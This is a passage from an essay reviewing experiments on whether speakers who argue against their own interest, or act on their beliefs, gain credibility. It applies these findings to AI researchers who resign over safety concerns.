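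Their first experiment used 66 White students at Ohio State University, none of them children of the university's graduates. Each read the opening of an essay by "Bill Johnston" about who should get free tuition at another university. In one version, Johnston was a finalist for a single scholarship and argued either that he deserved it most or that another finalist did. In the other, only one group could benefit, and Johnston, who was Black and whose parents had not attended the university, argued for either minority students or the children of alumni. The opening stated his position but gave no reasons for it. Participants rated his trustworthiness and their own surprise on scales from −3 to +3.

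| Johnston's position | Trustworthiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| For himself | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| For a rival finalist | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| For his own group | 1.36 | −1.26 |
| For another group | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Both unexpected positions surprised the students, but Johnston seemed more trustworthy only when he gave up the scholarship himself. When Petty and colleagues asked why he had written what he did, 39 per cent of those who saw him back a rival mentioned selflessness. Nobody in the group version mentioned selfishness or selflessness. Arguing against his own group had no clear effect on trust. The apparent fall was small enough to be chance, and it did not recur in a follow-up with 48 people that used speakers of both races.

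Each of the two self-interest conditions had only about 17 people, so the true gain in trust from backing a rival could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 points.

The second experiment had 288 participants and tested how closely people scrutinise arguments, using only the group version. A student wrote an article in favour of free tuition for members of one group in return for work on campus. He was either Black with no alumni parents or White with alumni parents, and he argued either for his own group or for the other one. In the strong articles he argued, for example, that the savings would pay for better research and teaching and help to recruit outstanding professors. In the weak ones he cited paint, mowing machinery and shrubbery as benefits. Participants then rated the programme from 1 to 9.

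| Readers | Arguments | Writer backed own group | Writer backed other group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Strong | 5.04 | 5.94 | +0.90 |
| All | Weak | 4.83 | 4.65 | −0.18 |
| Low need for cognition | Strong | 5.00 | 6.07 | +1.07 |
| Low need for cognition | Weak | 5.35 | 4.45 | −0.90 |
| High need for cognition | Strong | 5.08 | 5.80 | +0.72 |
| High need for cognition | Weak | 4.32 | 4.84 | +0.52 |

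Argument quality made almost no difference overall when the writer backed his own group, but strong arguments beat weak ones by 1.29 points when he backed the other group. As Petty and colleagues predicted, surprise had made people read more carefully. Most of the extra care came from people who do not usually enjoy thinking hard.

### Why surprise can help a strong case and hurt a weak one

We can write an audience's attitude as c + kq, where q is +1 for strong arguments and −1 for weak ones. Here c is the credit the audience gives regardless of argument quality, and k is how closely it examines the arguments. In the second experiment, c was about 4.94 and k about 0.10 when the writer backed his own group. When he backed the other group, c rose to about 5.30 and k to about 0.65.

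Surprise therefore added 0.36 points of credit and 0.54 points of scrutiny. Both help a strong case, hence the increase of 0.90, but scrutiny hurts a weak case, hence the fall of 0.18. In general, surprise hurts a weak case only when it adds more scrutiny than credit.

The evidence that a surprising position makes weak arguments less persuasive is thin. Based on the spread of scores that Petty and colleagues published, the fall of 0.18 for weak arguments is about half its standard error and could easily be noise, whereas the gain for strong arguments is about three times its standard error. A clear loss for weak arguments appears only among people low in need for cognition. That comparison involved 76 people, and the fall of 0.90 was about twice its standard error, barely enough to pass a conventional significance test. People high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, liked the programme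 more when the writer surprised them, even when the arguments were weak.

Arguing against self-interest helped only the Black student, who won more support for the programme by arguing for alumni's children than by arguing for minorities (5.62 against 4.75). It made no difference which group the White student backed. Petty and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that White participants may have paid more attention to the position a Black writer took.

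According to Priester and Petty, speakers who argue against their own interest gain trust and face less scrutiny, so c rises and k falls in the same equation. A weak case becomes more persuasive both because the speaker is trusted more and because fewer people notice that the case is weak. A strong case also benefits from the trust but loses some of the advantage of being strong. If this carries over to AI, a researcher's lost shares would add the most persuasiveness to the parts of a resignation letter that have the least support.

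A departing researcher's warning, if believed, would usually hurt both the researcher's own finances and those of former colleagues. No experiment described here tested a speaker who argued against both interests at once. Petty and colleagues thought that when trust and surprise occur together, trust has the stronger effect and people scrutinize the argument less. On that view, people might take the researcher's word if a headline is about a forfeited fortune, but read the argument if it is about an insider turning on the company. Petty and colleagues never compared the two kinds of speaker in a single test of scrutiny, but they recommended doing so.

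Scrutiny also doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In these experiments, "strong" arguments were ones that had produced mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest, whether or not they were true. Readers can judge whether shrubbery is a good reason to change tuition policy, but they are much less able to judge a claim about how an unreleased AI model behaves, and scrutinising the claim more closely may not help.

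### How far the results apply

The participants in Wood's and Petty's experiments were American students earning course credit. Petty and colleagues excluded minority students and the children of alumni so that no participant would gain or lose from the proposal. This made the test cleaner, but it also meant that participants had little reason to care about the proposal, which concerned a programme at a university they did not attend.

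People give less weight to who is speaking when the issue matters to them. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker, and told some of them that they would discuss the topic later. Those who expected a discussion responded to the number of arguments and ignored how likeable the speaker was. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) likewise found that a speaker's expertise mattered most when the issue did not affect the audience personally. A resignation may therefore have the most influence on people who think AI risk does not concern them, and less on a legislator preparing to vote on it.

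The experimenters also supplied the expectation that the speaker then violated. They told readers that Johnston was a finalist, or that Jim opposed unlimited free speech, and nobody disputed it. With AI companies, readers bring their own expectations, and these conflict. People who expect staff to defend their employer will find a warning surprising, while those who think that talk of doom is a way to advertise powerful products will expect the warning and discount it, as the model predicts. Petty and colleagues noted that acting against one's interest earns no extra trust where people already expect it, so resignations over safety may stop earning extra trust if they become routine.

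An audience can also be wrong about a speaker's interests. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes how advertising and public relations agencies pay writers to pose as delighted customers online, even adding typing errors so that the reviews look like the work of ordinary people with no stake in the sale. In the laboratory, a booklet told participants what the speaker's stake was, but readers elsewhere have to find this out for themselves, and most won't check whether a critic holds shares in a rival.

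The work on scrutiny also needs repeating on a larger scale. Petty and colleagues reproduced the older finding that speakers gain trust by arguing against their own interest, but with few participants. Their result for group interest rests on one experiment, and they did not directly test whether surprise and uncertainty about the speaker's motives caused the closer reading. When Wood tried to extend the 1978 findings, she found clear effects on how people saw the speaker but a doubtful effect on what they came to believe. She and Petty's group both measured opinions minutes after the message, so their results can't show whether any change lasted.

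None of the speakers in these experiments had given anything up. Johnston would have lost his scholarship only if the university had taken his advice, and the lawyer would have lost votes only if company workers had resented his speech. A researcher who forfeits shares by resigning loses them even if no one listens to the warning. The laboratory evidence therefore fits Hubinger's warning from inside Anthropic better than it fits Coxon's resignation.

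## Political figures and newspapers that break with their own side

Unlike participants reading a booklet in a lab experiment, voters already have views about politicians and newspapers, and many distrust anyone from the other party. They still tend to trust public figures who go against their own side. It is less certain that these figures change voters' minds, and any change is usually small.

### Praising opponents and criticising allies

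Combs and Keller (2010) ran three experiments in which a politician either praised an opponent or did something more usual, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. Participants trusted the politician more when he praised his opponent and were more willing to consider voting for him. Party affiliation did not limit the effect. *Building trust in a counterinsurgency context* (Combs, Garris and colleagues) describes two similar American experiments and a third that reproduced the result in Saudi Arabia. But people may like a politician who praises an opponent partly because he seems gracious, and a researcher who accuses an employer of recklessness is unlikely to get that benefit.

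In *Shot by the Messenger*, Baum and Groeling (2008) tested criticism as well as praise. They showed 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a video about a domestic spying scandal and a web article about the Iraq war. In both, Republican or Democratic members of Congress praised or criticised President George W. Bush, a Republican. The reports appeared to come from either CNN or Fox News. The students then rated Bush's handling of national security.

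Baum and Groeling call a message costly if it harms the speaker's own party, as when a Democrat praises Bush or a Republican criticises him. Students who supported neither party were about 14 percentage points less likely to disapprove of Bush after hearing Democrats praise him than after hearing Republicans criticise him. When the messages were predictable, it made no reliable difference whether these students heard Democrats criticise Bush or Republicans praise him.

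Warnings about AI resemble the Republican criticism, which seems to have contributed little to that 14-point gap. The published regression table contradicts the text and appears to mislabel a row for independents. If we relabel the row to match the text, Democratic praise accounts for about four-fifths of the gap, and independents responded to Republican criticism much as they did to Democratic criticism. Republican students, however, were about 12 points more likely to disapprove of Bush when the criticism came from Republicans, although this result falls short of the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Democrats showed no clear difference, perhaps because so few of them approved of Bush to begin with.

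The network mattered too. The estimated chance of disapproving of Bush was 47 per cent after praise on a network the students considered liberal and 77 per cent after criticism on one they considered conservative. This comparison is better controlled than the one between parties, because the reports were identical apart from the network's name, while the politicians' remarks differed. Baum and Groeling found so little Democratic praise of Bush that they attributed a Republican senator's remarks to a Democrat. Every group saw a report, so the results can't show how much any one message changed opinion.

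### Correcting a rumour about health reform

After the US Congress passed a health care law in 2010, many Americans believed a false rumour that it would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, surveyed 1,701 adults online in May 2010. Some read no story, some read a news story containing only the rumour, and others read the rumour with a correction citing the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. Two further groups read a story that also quoted a politician rejecting the rumour, either John Isakson, a Republican senator, or Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman.

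| What people read | Rejected the rumour, everyone | Rejected the rumour, attentive readers |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% |

The attentive readers were the 55 per cent who passed two checks on whether they were following the survey's instructions. Among them, the Republican's quotation had the highest rejection rate, nine points above the Democrat's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time if the speaker's party had no effect. In the full sample, adding the Republican to the non-partisan correction raised rejection by only one point. Berinsky reasonably argued that people who skim a story will miss who is speaking in its last paragraph. But most people skim the news, so the full sample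 may be the better guide to how a real audience would respond.

The speaker's party had a clearer effect on support for the law. Among attentive readers, 48 per cent supported it after the Republican's correction and 37 per cent after the Democrat's. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 3 per cent of the time. Isakson contradicted his party, but he also had an interest in defending the provisions behind the rumour, which he had helped to draft.

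The effect of the corrections also faded quickly. Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive readers again about a week later. Among those who had read the Republican's correction, the share who rejected the rumour had fallen by about ten points, and the differences between the five groups were no longer statistically reliable. In a second study of 1,000 people, Berinsky used only the Republican correction, and its advantage over the rumour alone also faded between October and November. If the effect of AI warnings fades as quickly, a resignation that makes headlines for a few days may have little influence on a law that takes a year to pass.

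### Correcting misinformation about climate change

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, reported a larger advantage for Republican speakers. They described the experiment in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). After a pilot with 970 people, they recruited 1,338 through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Most then read a correction giving the scientific consensus, attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

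The scientists' correction made people moderately more likely to accept the consensus, and the Democrats' correction helped only slightly. Republicans and independents responded most to the Republican correction. It moved opinion on whether climate change is a serious problem by as much as 15 per cent more than the scientists' correction did. Benegal and Scruggs suggested that people listen because this stance is rare among Republicans and can hurt them politically. They gave the example of Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost a primary election in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

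A later experiment on climate change, COVID-19 and vaccines found no such benefit. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) compared corrections that cited a scientific consensus with ordinary corrections, whereas many earlier studies had compared them with no correction at all. Consensus corrections endorsed by members of the reader's own party worked no better than ordinary ones. Readers found consensus corrections less credible when the other party endorsed them, and those endorsements may have strengthened the false belief.

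That result suggests that earlier corrections worked partly because they gave people accurate information, whoever the source was. It does not fully explain Benegal and Scruggs's result, because they also compared corrections from Republicans with corrections from scientists. But it is a good reason not to expect a 15 per cent advantage on other topics.

### When a newspaper endorses the other side

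Newspaper endorsements provide evidence from real election campaigns. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2009) models a newspaper much like Letterie and Swank's biased adviser. In the model, a left-leaning paper needs less evidence to endorse the Democrat than a right-leaning one does, and readers take this into account.

In the model, an endorsement's weight with readers is φ(z)/q. Here q is the chance readers gave the endorsement before it appeared, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, the point with a share q of the area above it. Chiang and Knight put the chance that the New York Times would endorse the Democrat, Al Gore, in 2000 at 90 per cent, so its endorsement of Gore had a weight of about 0.2, but an endorsement of Bush would have had a weight of about 1.8.

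The surprising endorsement would count nine times as much as the expected one but was only a ninth as likely, so a newspaper with a known bias cannot, on average, push these readers towards its favoured party. The same rule applied to the car advertisements discussed earlier.

To test the model, Chiang and Knight used daily surveys of 32,014 people from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns. They compared readers interviewed before their newspaper's endorsement with readers interviewed after it, which helps account for people choosing newspapers they already agree with. They estimated that surprising endorsements from the Chicago Sun-Times and the Denver Post in 2000 persuaded about 3 per cent of readers to switch candidates. The New York Times's endorsement of Gore and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of Bush persuaded less than 1 per cent. When Chiang and Knight treated all endorsements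 as equally credible, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence for this pattern is good but not conclusive. When Chiang and Knight allowed support among each newspaper's readers to follow its own trend, the effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level. When they let these trends differ more flexibly, the estimate grew but was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

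Three per cent is much less than the 14 or 15 points in the experiments on Bush and climate change. But the experimenters asked for opinions right after people read or watched a message, while the newspaper readers had been following a presidential campaign for months and were choosing a candidate. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the effect of a single surprising statement in public life.

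### Shared identity

A Republican who corrects other Republicans is more credible to them because he is saying something unexpected and because he belongs to their party, which gives them reason to think he shares their interests. Baum and Groeling treated these as separate sources of credibility. Most AI researchers have only the first when they address the public.

Surprise alone may make a message more persuasive. In Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, Democrats also agreed more with climate science when the correction came from a Republican rather than a Democrat. Berinsky found a similar pattern among Democrats, although his groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

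Other results suggest that much of the persuasive effect comes from the identity that speaker and audience share. In Baum and Groeling's experiment, Republican criticism of Bush did more damage than Democratic criticism, but only among Republicans. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, separated the effect of the speaker from the effect of the words more cleanly. Participants heard speeches for and against immigration, delivered either by Barack Obama and Donald Trump or by an actor reading the same words. Hearing the leader himself added to the effect of the words when the message was unexpected from him and the listener belonged to his party.

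Few people work in AI or identify with those who do. To most of the public, a departing researcher is more like the climate scientist in Benegal and Scruggs's experiment than like the Republican politician. The results for the Republican politician therefore probably overstate how far a researcher's warning would move the public. The warning is more likely to persuade other engineers, because they may see the researcher as a peer.

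Shared identity could matter more if the American parties take opposite sides on AI. In two experiments on immigration and energy, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that when politicians are polarised, people rely more on party endorsements and less on arguments. A Republican senator who repeated a researcher's warning might then persuade Republican voters whom the researcher could not.

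### Which side is an AI researcher breaking with?

A Republican senator's expected position is usually obvious, but a departing AI researcher may belong to a company, to the AI industry and to the AI safety movement, a loose network of people who have argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In Eagly's model, the effect of a warning would therefore depend on which group the audience has in mind.

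Chiang and Knight's formula shows how much this could matter. The chances in this table are invented, and the weights follow from them.

| How the audience sees the researcher | Chance it gave to a warning | Weight of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| A loyal member of the AI industry | 10% | 1.8 |
| A former employee in dispute with one company | 50% | 0.8 |
| A member of the AI safety movement | 90% | 0.2 |

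People should take the warning most seriously if they think the researcher has broken with the whole industry, because the warning would hurt every company where the researcher might own shares or look for work. This assumes that people expect the industry to play down the danger, not use it as advertising.

If the break seems to be with one company, the audience may suspect a grievance or ask which rival benefits. By Baum and Groeling's reasoning, attacking a competitor carries little risk for the speaker, as when a Democrat criticizes a Republican president. It is easier to see Jan Leike's criticism this way, because he moved to a rival, than Jacob Coxon's warning, which was about AI companies in general. If investors believed Coxon, the OpenAI shares he kept would lose value too.

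A researcher who came from the safety movement is not breaking with it by warning about AI, so the warning is as predictable as a habitual opponent's objection. Readers can often tell whether a researcher already feared AI from what he or she wrote before joining the company.

People in the safety movement also disagree about whether those who fear AI should help build it. A safety-minded researcher who quits Anthropic may be breaking with colleagues on that question, so the resignation could be evidence about whether safety work inside a company does any good, even if it adds little evidence about the danger of AI. It would be surprising if such a researcher said AI was less dangerous than they used to think, and with the chances in the table, that statement would have a weight of 1.8.

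## Experiments on advocates who act on what they say

A warning from someone who has feared AI for years is predictable, so by the reasoning above it should persuade few people. But acting on that fear may persuade people who would ignore the warning alone.

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people have evolved to look for actions that suggest a speaker believes what they say. He called these actions credibility-enhancing displays. Once humans had language, he argued, a speaker could profit by convincing others of something the speaker did not believe. Learners were harder to manipulate if they gave more weight to beliefs that their teachers acted on.

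Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, retell Henrich's example of a teacher who says that a wild mushroom is edible. Suppose a meal is worth 1 to the teacher and poisoning would be a loss of 99. If the teacher thinks the mushroom is safe with probability p, eating it makes sense only if p > 99(1 − p), or p is above 99 per cent. A teacher who eats it must therefore be nearly certain that it is safe, but a teacher could recommend it without believing that. Eating the mushroom need not be a sacrifice for a believer, since someone who is sure it is safe expects only to get a meal.

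Henrich's theory differs from accounts of signalling a hidden quality to a partner or rival. In Spence's model, a graduate's degree convinces an employer that he is productive, and she hires him without wanting a degree herself. In Henrich's theory, the learner adopts the advocate's belief, and often the practice too, while the advocate may gain nothing from being watched. A resignation could therefore convince people that the researcher is afraid without making them afraid too.

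Eating the mushroom also tests the teacher's belief, because the learner can see whether the teacher falls ill, whereas a researcher's resignation does not test whether AI is dangerous.

### Solar panels in Connecticut

The best field evidence comes from a campaign in Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer organiser who encouraged residents to buy solar panels at a group price. About two-thirds of the organisers did not buy panels through the campaign themselves. In the published study, Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018) found that those who did recruited 62.8 per cent more residents, across 58 towns with 1.4 million people. In a near-final draft, listed under Kraft-Todd and colleagues, the same team found a difference of 38 per cent across 56 towns, so the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the data and analysis.

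Organisers may have bought panels because their town had a good installer, who would have attracted other residents anyway. To address this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues compared towns by whether the organiser's roof got enough sun for panels, which should be unrelated to the organiser's enthusiasm or the installer's skill. Organisers with suitable roofs were 60 percentage points more likely to buy panels, and their towns had about 16 more installations. Dividing 16 by 0.6 gives the estimated effect of an organiser buying panels, which is 27 extra installations per town, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10 to 45.

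This is good evidence that the organiser's purchase mattered, but it does not show why. Organisers who had been through the process could also answer practical questions about it, which would help them recruit even if nobody cared about their sincerity.

The team therefore ran three online experiments. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an organiser who had either bought panels or chosen not to. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 5.06 if the organiser had bought panels and 3.97 if he had not.

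In the second, 399 people also read that they had overheard the organiser say in confidence what he thought of solar power. A favourable remark raised the average score from 2.40 to 5.20, while buying panels himself raised it only from 3.60 to 4.00. An organiser who had no panels but privately praised them scored 4.89, compared with 2.46 for one who had bought them but privately doubted them. Readers were apparently willing to overlook hypocrisy if they knew what the organiser really thought.

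If that carries over to AI, a leaked message in which an executive admits being frightened might persuade more people than a resignation would. It would also make a later resignation less informative, because people would already know what the executive believed. But real audiences might suspect that the leak was staged, a suspicion the experiment left little room for.

The third experiment, with 1,206 people, covered four rarer habits: wearing a mask when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants, buying carbon offsets for flights and buying only used goods. Advocates who practised the habit were again more persuasive, but the effect was about a third of a standard deviation, compared with three-quarters in the first experiment.

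In all these studies, the advocates did exactly what they were asking others to do. Departing researchers resign, but they mostly want governments or companies to act, so studies of support for policy are a closer match.

### Climate researchers' own carbon footprints

In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, Shahzeen Attari recalls giving a seminar on energy use, after which an audience member asked why anyone should listen to her when she had flown to the meeting. She then tested whether such attacks work, together with David Krantz and Elke Weber. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes their surveys of about 3,000 Americans, who read about a climate researcher giving a talk on saving energy. Readers minded a wasteful home more than frequent flying, although Attari notes that flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint.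 Buying carbon offsets only partly restored the researcher's credibility.

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, tested whether a researcher's large carbon footprint also reduces support for the policies he recommends. Each of 3,646 people read about a researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When asked about his own home, the researcher described either a modest, efficient one or a large one with high energy bills.

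On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the efficient researcher averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07, a gap of 22 per cent of the scale. Support for the policy was typically only about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher was wasteful, a gap of 5 per cent. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points and could have been chance.

Even the credibility gap may come partly from the scale itself. One of its six items asks whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, which is what the experimenters varied. If every reader had gone from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that item alone, the score would have fallen by 0.33, or three-quarters of the observed difference. The item's actual effect was probably smaller, but readers may have doubted the researcher's science less than the overall difference suggests.

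In a second study, with 1,772 people, the researcher had cut his energy use after years of waste. His credibility returned to roughly the level of someone who had always been frugal, and partial reform worked about as well as complete reform. When people stop building AI after years of doing so, audiences may likewise judge them by what they do now.

### When more virtue adds nothing

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested whether an advocate can also be too virtuous. They recruited 2,362 Americans and analysed data from 2,204 of them. The advocate, Katherine Branner, was either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour. She recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10 per cent more than the standard one.

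In the unsustainable version, she had not signed up for the plan, ate a lot of meat and made no effort to fly less. In the somewhat sustainable version, she had signed up, had cut down on meat and avoided flying when she could. In the highly sustainable version, she had signed up, ate no meat or cheese, never flew, and had a home in the top 1 per cent for energy efficiency. Readers rated her credibility from −1 to +1 and their own interest in the plan from 1 to 5.

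| Branner's lifestyle | Scientist: credibility | Scientist: interest in plan | Neighbour: credibility | Neighbour: interest in plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 2.57 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 3.08 | 0.59 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 2.97 | 0.56 | 2.95 |

Inconsistency damaged the scientist's credibility much more than the neighbour's. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard, which would hurt AI researchers who appear not to act on their own warnings.

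They had also expected some do-gooder derogation, in which people disparage someone whose moral conduct seems like a criticism of their own, but the evidence for it was weak. Across both roles, the highly sustainable Branner attracted 0.1 points less interest than the somewhat sustainable one, a difference that would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. But the confidence interval runs from −0.23 to +0.02, so the extra sacrifices are unlikely to have increased interest by more than a trivial amount.

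Both versions of Branner had bought the plan she was recommending, and that seems to have been enough. By analogy, a researcher who gives up $20 million may seem no more credible than one who gives up $2 million, as long as both have clearly acted on what they say. These experiments compared advocates who acted with advocates who did not, but had no version that left out the advocate's conduct, so they can't show whether acting adds credibility or only avoids losing it. They also measured what people said they would do after reading about an invented person, which may differ from what they would actually do.

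### Religious displays

Researchers first used Henrich's theory mainly to explain religion, where believers make large sacrifices for claims that nobody can check. Forecasts of extinction are also hard to check, so this work is relevant to them.

Most of the evidence is correlational. Studies of American Christians, and of Czechs and Slovaks, found that people whose parents had visibly practised their religion were more likely to believe as adults. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a cross-cultural study in which parents' religious displays predicted supernatural belief better than people's thinking style did. Such studies usually ask adults to recall their childhood, and believers may remember their parents as more devout than they really were. Devout parents also differ from others in what they teach and whom their children meet.

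Family income may also matter. Lang, Palíšek and Chvaja (2026), in *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*, used a survey that began with 3,370 American teenagers and followed them into their twenties. Those whose parents had earned more were slightly more likely to lose their belief in God. If richer parents also practise their religion less visibly, income could explain part of the link between parents' displays and children's belief.

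In *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018) gave 185 Irish Catholics a news article about a cleric who died for others, unrepentant sexual abuse by clergy, or cookery. Neither religious article reliably changed belief in God, identification with Catholicism or rejection of Church teaching. In a timed word-sorting task meant to detect unspoken associations, readers of both religious articles linked religious words with "real" slightly more than the cookery group did. The difference was not statistically reliable, and credibility is an unlikely explanation because the abuse article should have weakened that association.

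However, how much religious practice people had seen from their parents predicted all three stated attitudes. Turpin and colleagues suggest that displays may shape belief over years of childhood, and that one more display may make no difference to an adult. With about 60 people in each group, their experiment would also probably have missed an effect the size of the one in the third solar experiment. Still, most people hear of a resignation through a single news story about a stranger's sacrifice, and in this experiment such a story had no measurable effect.

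### What AI researchers do apart from resigning

Some people who fear AI have changed what they work on. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop modern neural networks, turned his research towards AI safety in 2023 and founded a non-profit safety laboratory, LawZero, in 2025. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in 2025 that he now put more effort into raising awareness than into research. Changing fields takes years and is hard to fake, but safety research brings funding and attention, so someone pretending to be worried would not necessarily lose by switching. Bengio's move is more informative than Soares's, because Soares had already spent years warning about AI.

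Researchers can sacrifice more by refusing to advance the technology. Joseph Redmon, who created the widely used image-recognition system YOLO, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. He gave up a field in which he was already well known, though his worries did not include extinction. Soares's institute decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research unpublished by default, partly to avoid helping others build dangerous systems faster. Its researchers gave up some recognition, but outsiders could no longer judge the quality of that work.

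Soares told a journalist in 2025 that he does not put money into a retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason and added that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use the money.

Suppose a dollar saved for old age is worth 1.5 times as much to someone as a dollar spent now, but only if no catastrophe happens first. If p is the chance of catastrophe, saving makes sense when 1.5(1 − p) > 1, which means p is below one-third. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent should therefore keep saving, and critics would be wrong to call that hypocrisy.

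However, not saving is weak evidence of fear. Many people save nothing without ever having thought about AI, and Hendrycks's answer shows that someone who expects AI to make everybody rich might stop saving too. Nobody has checked these interview accounts of private conduct either, so they are still mostly talk, whereas anyone can see that Bengio has changed his research.

### Fearing AI and building it

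In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. All three have kept building more powerful systems, as have many of their employees, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, who gives high odds of extinction. Critics argue that people who believed this would stop, so those who continue must be insincere or reckless.

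The usual reply is that leaving would hand the work to less careful people. Anthropic has made this argument about itself, saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders than to leave the lead to others.

The reply is coherent. Believing that extinction is likely doesn't by itself make a researcher a hypocrite for staying. If she wants to prevent a catastrophe, her choice should depend on whether staying or leaving makes one more likely. Suppose she puts the chance at 50 per cent if she stays and 50.01 per cent if someone less careful replaces her. By her own estimates she should stay, even though she thinks a disaster is as likely as not. If her work adds more danger by speeding up a race between companies than her care removes, she should leave, even if she thinks the total risk is small.

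But the reply is also convenient, because staying pays best. An employee who cared only about money would stay too, and could give the same explanation, so staying is not a credibility-enhancing display even when the explanation is true. Every company can also make this argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, and OpenAI's founders had worried about leaving the technology to Google. Each group may have been sincere, but they cannot all have been the most careful, and each new company added a competitor to the race.

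Audiences may hold an advocate's behaviour against a policy even when the two are consistent. Someone who favours a carbon tax can own a large house without contradiction, since the tax would apply to everyone, but in Attari and colleagues' experiment the large house still reduced support for the tax. The second solar experiment is more encouraging for employees who stay, because readers overlooked the organiser's failure to act once they had heard what he said in private. Employees who want the public to believe them could offer similar evidence by stating in advance what would make them leave, in terms an outsider could check.

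## When sacrifice makes the speaker less persuasive

A researcher who gives up a fortune because the work is too dangerous seems to criticise every colleague who carries on with it. People resent implied criticism, and their resentment can reduce the speaker's influence. A sacrifice can also make the speaker seem unlike the audience, or so committed that no evidence could change their mind.

An audience that reacts in one of these ways may still believe the warning. Someone can dislike a speaker but still think he is sincere and become more worried about AI. Most experiments on such backlash measured whether people liked the speaker or thought him moral, so they are weaker evidence about persuasion than they may seem.

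### Colleagues who went along

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four experiments on how people judge those who refuse on principle to do what others have done. In one task, described in detail in *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017), participants were asked to pick the likeliest burglar from three suspects. Two were white, and the third was a Black man with a criminal record and no alibi, which made him the obvious choice. Participants then saw a form on which someone else had supposedly refused to choose, calling the task offensive. Those who had accused the Black suspect disliked the refuser, but observers who had not done the task preferred the refuser to someone who had gone along with it.

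Participants seemed to dislike the refuser because they believed the refuser would look down on people who had complied. They did not show this dislike when they had first written about a trait or value important to them, perhaps because they felt less need to defend themselves.

That last result is in doubt. A project that repeated 100 published psychology studies ran the experiment again online with 75 people, and the writing task made no reliable difference. Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in "Failed" Replications*, argued that this was not a fair test. Participants in the original study had eight minutes to write and typically produced 112 words, compared with 29 words online. The refuser was also meant to be a peer, but the typical age gap online was 15 years. In any case, the online version had no observers, so it could not test the contrast between people who complied and people who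 only watched.

*When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen, 2018) found a similar contrast in a milder setting. Participants learned about grocery shops that sell food without packaging. Some first had the chance to support a petition for more of these shops, and declined. Everyone then read a post by "Tim", who had signed the petition either to protect the environment or to save money. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the 214 people in the analysis.

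| Readers | Tim's reason for signing | Opinion of Tim | Liking for the shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had declined to sign | Environment | 4.41 | 4.40 |
| Had declined to sign | Saving money | 5.08 | 4.91 |
| Had not been asked | Environment | 5.65 | 5.26 |
| Had not been asked | Saving money | 4.98 | 4.86 |

Acting on principle lowered Tim's rating by 0.67 points among people who had declined and raised it by 0.67 among people who had never faced the choice. Liking for the shops followed the same pattern, but neither of those two gaps was statistically reliable by itself. Bolderdijk and colleagues also excluded 19 people who had agreed to sign, all from the group that was asked. That group therefore lost its keenest members while the other kept its own, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

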